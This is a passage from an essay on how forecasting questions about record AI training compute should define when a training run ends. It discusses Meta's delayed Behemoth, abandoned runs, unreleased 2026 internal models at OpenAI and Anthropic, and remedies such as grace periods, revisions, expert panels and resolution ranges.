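Meta also described how it had post-trained Behemoth, so pretraining was probably finished, or nearly finished, by April 2025. If so, the choice of endpoint hardly changes the amount of compute, but it does change the date. The experiment ended in April 2025 if the endpoint is the first announcement, but it may never have ended if the endpoint is release or the publication of principal results.

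Meta had intended to release Behemoth, a Llama 4 model, at a developer event in April, then moved the date to June and then to "fall or later", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*. Meta's engineers were reportedly "struggling" to improve the model enough. Crouse (2025), in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, gives a similar account, but both articles rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Meta doesn't seem to have released Behemoth since.

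The rule awkwardly excludes Behemoth, although anyone can estimate its compute from Meta's own figures. GPT-4 counts because OpenAI published its results, even though the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explicitly withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute. Behemoth wasn't a candidate for the world record in 2025, since Grok 3 had used several times as much compute, but if it had held the record, the rule would have excluded the best-documented record holder.

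Other abandoned runs leave even less evidence, because a developer that stops a run when the model isn't learning has no principal results to publish and little reason to mention the failure. Excluding these runs is harmless for questions about the abilities of the best models, since the failed models have no users. But it biases answers to questions about how much a company is willing to risk on one attempt, because the riskiest runs are presumably more likely to fail.

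The rule also treats the same failure differently depending on what happens later. If an experiment includes all development compute up to publication, the abandoned attempt in the invented 190-unit effort adds 30 units, because the developer went on to publish a model. If the main run had failed too, the developer would have published nothing, and none of the 190 units would count towards an experiment, even if the developer had used more compute than any rival.

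### The internal models of 2026

Abandoned models usually matter less than successful ones. In 2026, however, developers kept some of the most capable models for internal use.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company published the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and a paper by outside mathematicians who had checked the argument. It described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, but didn't give its name, size or training compute. The public couldn't use the model (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*).

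Under the definition above, the training experiment was still open that day, because the published proof was a result of *using* the model. Training a model to reason in general and then giving it a geometry problem are two separate activities, and the proof belongs to the second. A resolver could still argue that the experiment had ended, since the proof was public, correct and more important than any table of test scores. OpenAI also reported how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute at answering time, but this measured performance on only one problem.

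Even if the resolver accepts the proof as the endpoint, the endpoint rule gives only a date. OpenAI published none of the figures that outsiders need to estimate compute, so the question can resolve only if someone guesses the amount.

The same model can also produce many results. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude. If every result counted as an endpoint, a single training run could have hundreds of endpoints. The criteria therefore have to specify either the first result or results about the model itself.

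Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but the mathematical results support their claims about capability.

The unreleased models may not have broken the compute record. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and an internal model could outperform a public one in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2" but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many "exploratory versions" that it trains without intending to release them. Some of these versions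 may be new pretraining runs, while others may be variations on an existing model that took little compute. Still, given how capable these models are and how well funded the companies are, it would be surprising if none of the unreleased models had used more compute than the published record holder.

If developers did keep their best models internal, the lag would grow from months to years. At fourfold annual growth, two years without a publication would leave the published record a factor of 16 below the true one, and a forecaster who looked only at public data would see no growth. Growth in the true record might also slow. Some of the people Mills interviewed wanted the companies to stop training new models, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. A flat published record is therefore compatible with very different amounts of hidden training.

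### Remedies and their costs

The simplest correction is a grace period. The question covers runs completed by the end of 2029, but the resolver waits until the end of 2030 for developers to publish them. A year would have been long enough for GPT-4, though not for Behemoth or Model 2. Forecasters have to wait another year for their scores, which slows their learning from mistakes and, in a market, ties up their money. The resolver also needs to know when each run ended, because the run behind a model published in June 2030 could have ended before or after the deadline. With fourfold annual growth, including a run from the wrong year could make the answer four times too large.

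The resolver could instead settle the question on time and revise the answer when new facts appear. Important facts can appear months later, as when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but didn't report its training cost until September. With this method, no score is final. Revisions also change what people should forecast, because discovering a hidden run can only raise the record. A forecaster who expects revisions should therefore aim above the first published figure. A single revision on a date fixed in advance would limit these problems, but it would miss anything published after that date.

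An expert panel, as in the XPT, can estimate the compute and cost of unpublished runs from evidence such as chip purchases, electricity use and company spending. Some quantities can only be estimated by judgement. One is "effective compute", which METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used in a forecasting study. It is how much more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model with older algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Nobody is likely to test this at full scale.

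When a question depends on a panel, forecasters have to predict what the panel will believe. Cotra's guess about unreleased runs spanned a factor of four, and a panel in 2030 may know no more about such runs than she did. The people who know the most about them work for the developers and may not be free to share what they know.

A range more accurately represents what the resolver knows. The largest published run gives the lower end, since the true record can't be smaller, and a panel could set the upper end from the compute that the leading companies had available. Suppose the range is 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A question about whether the record has passed 5 × 10^26 resolves Yes, and one about 10^28 resolves No. The platform has to annul a question about 2 × 10^27, because the record could be on either side of that threshold. Forecasters then get no credit for their forecasts, as happened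 to those who gave 90% on Metaculus' question about a 10^26 FLOP model. Careful forecasting would have been most useful on the questions that a range leaves open. A range causes a different problem for questions that ask for a number, because the usual scoring rules need a single value.

The last option is to ask only about published models. The Metaculus branch that the workshop used had questions about the most compute used to train a "published" AI system by mid-2019 and mid-2020. Such questions take little work to resolve and can be settled soon after the deadline. But, as with the question about company statements, the answer also depends on disclosure. Someone who is 90% sure that a developer will complete a run of a certain size by the deadline, and 60% sure that it will publish the model in time if it does, should forecast 54%. The word "published" should therefore be in the question's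 title as well as in the resolution criteria.
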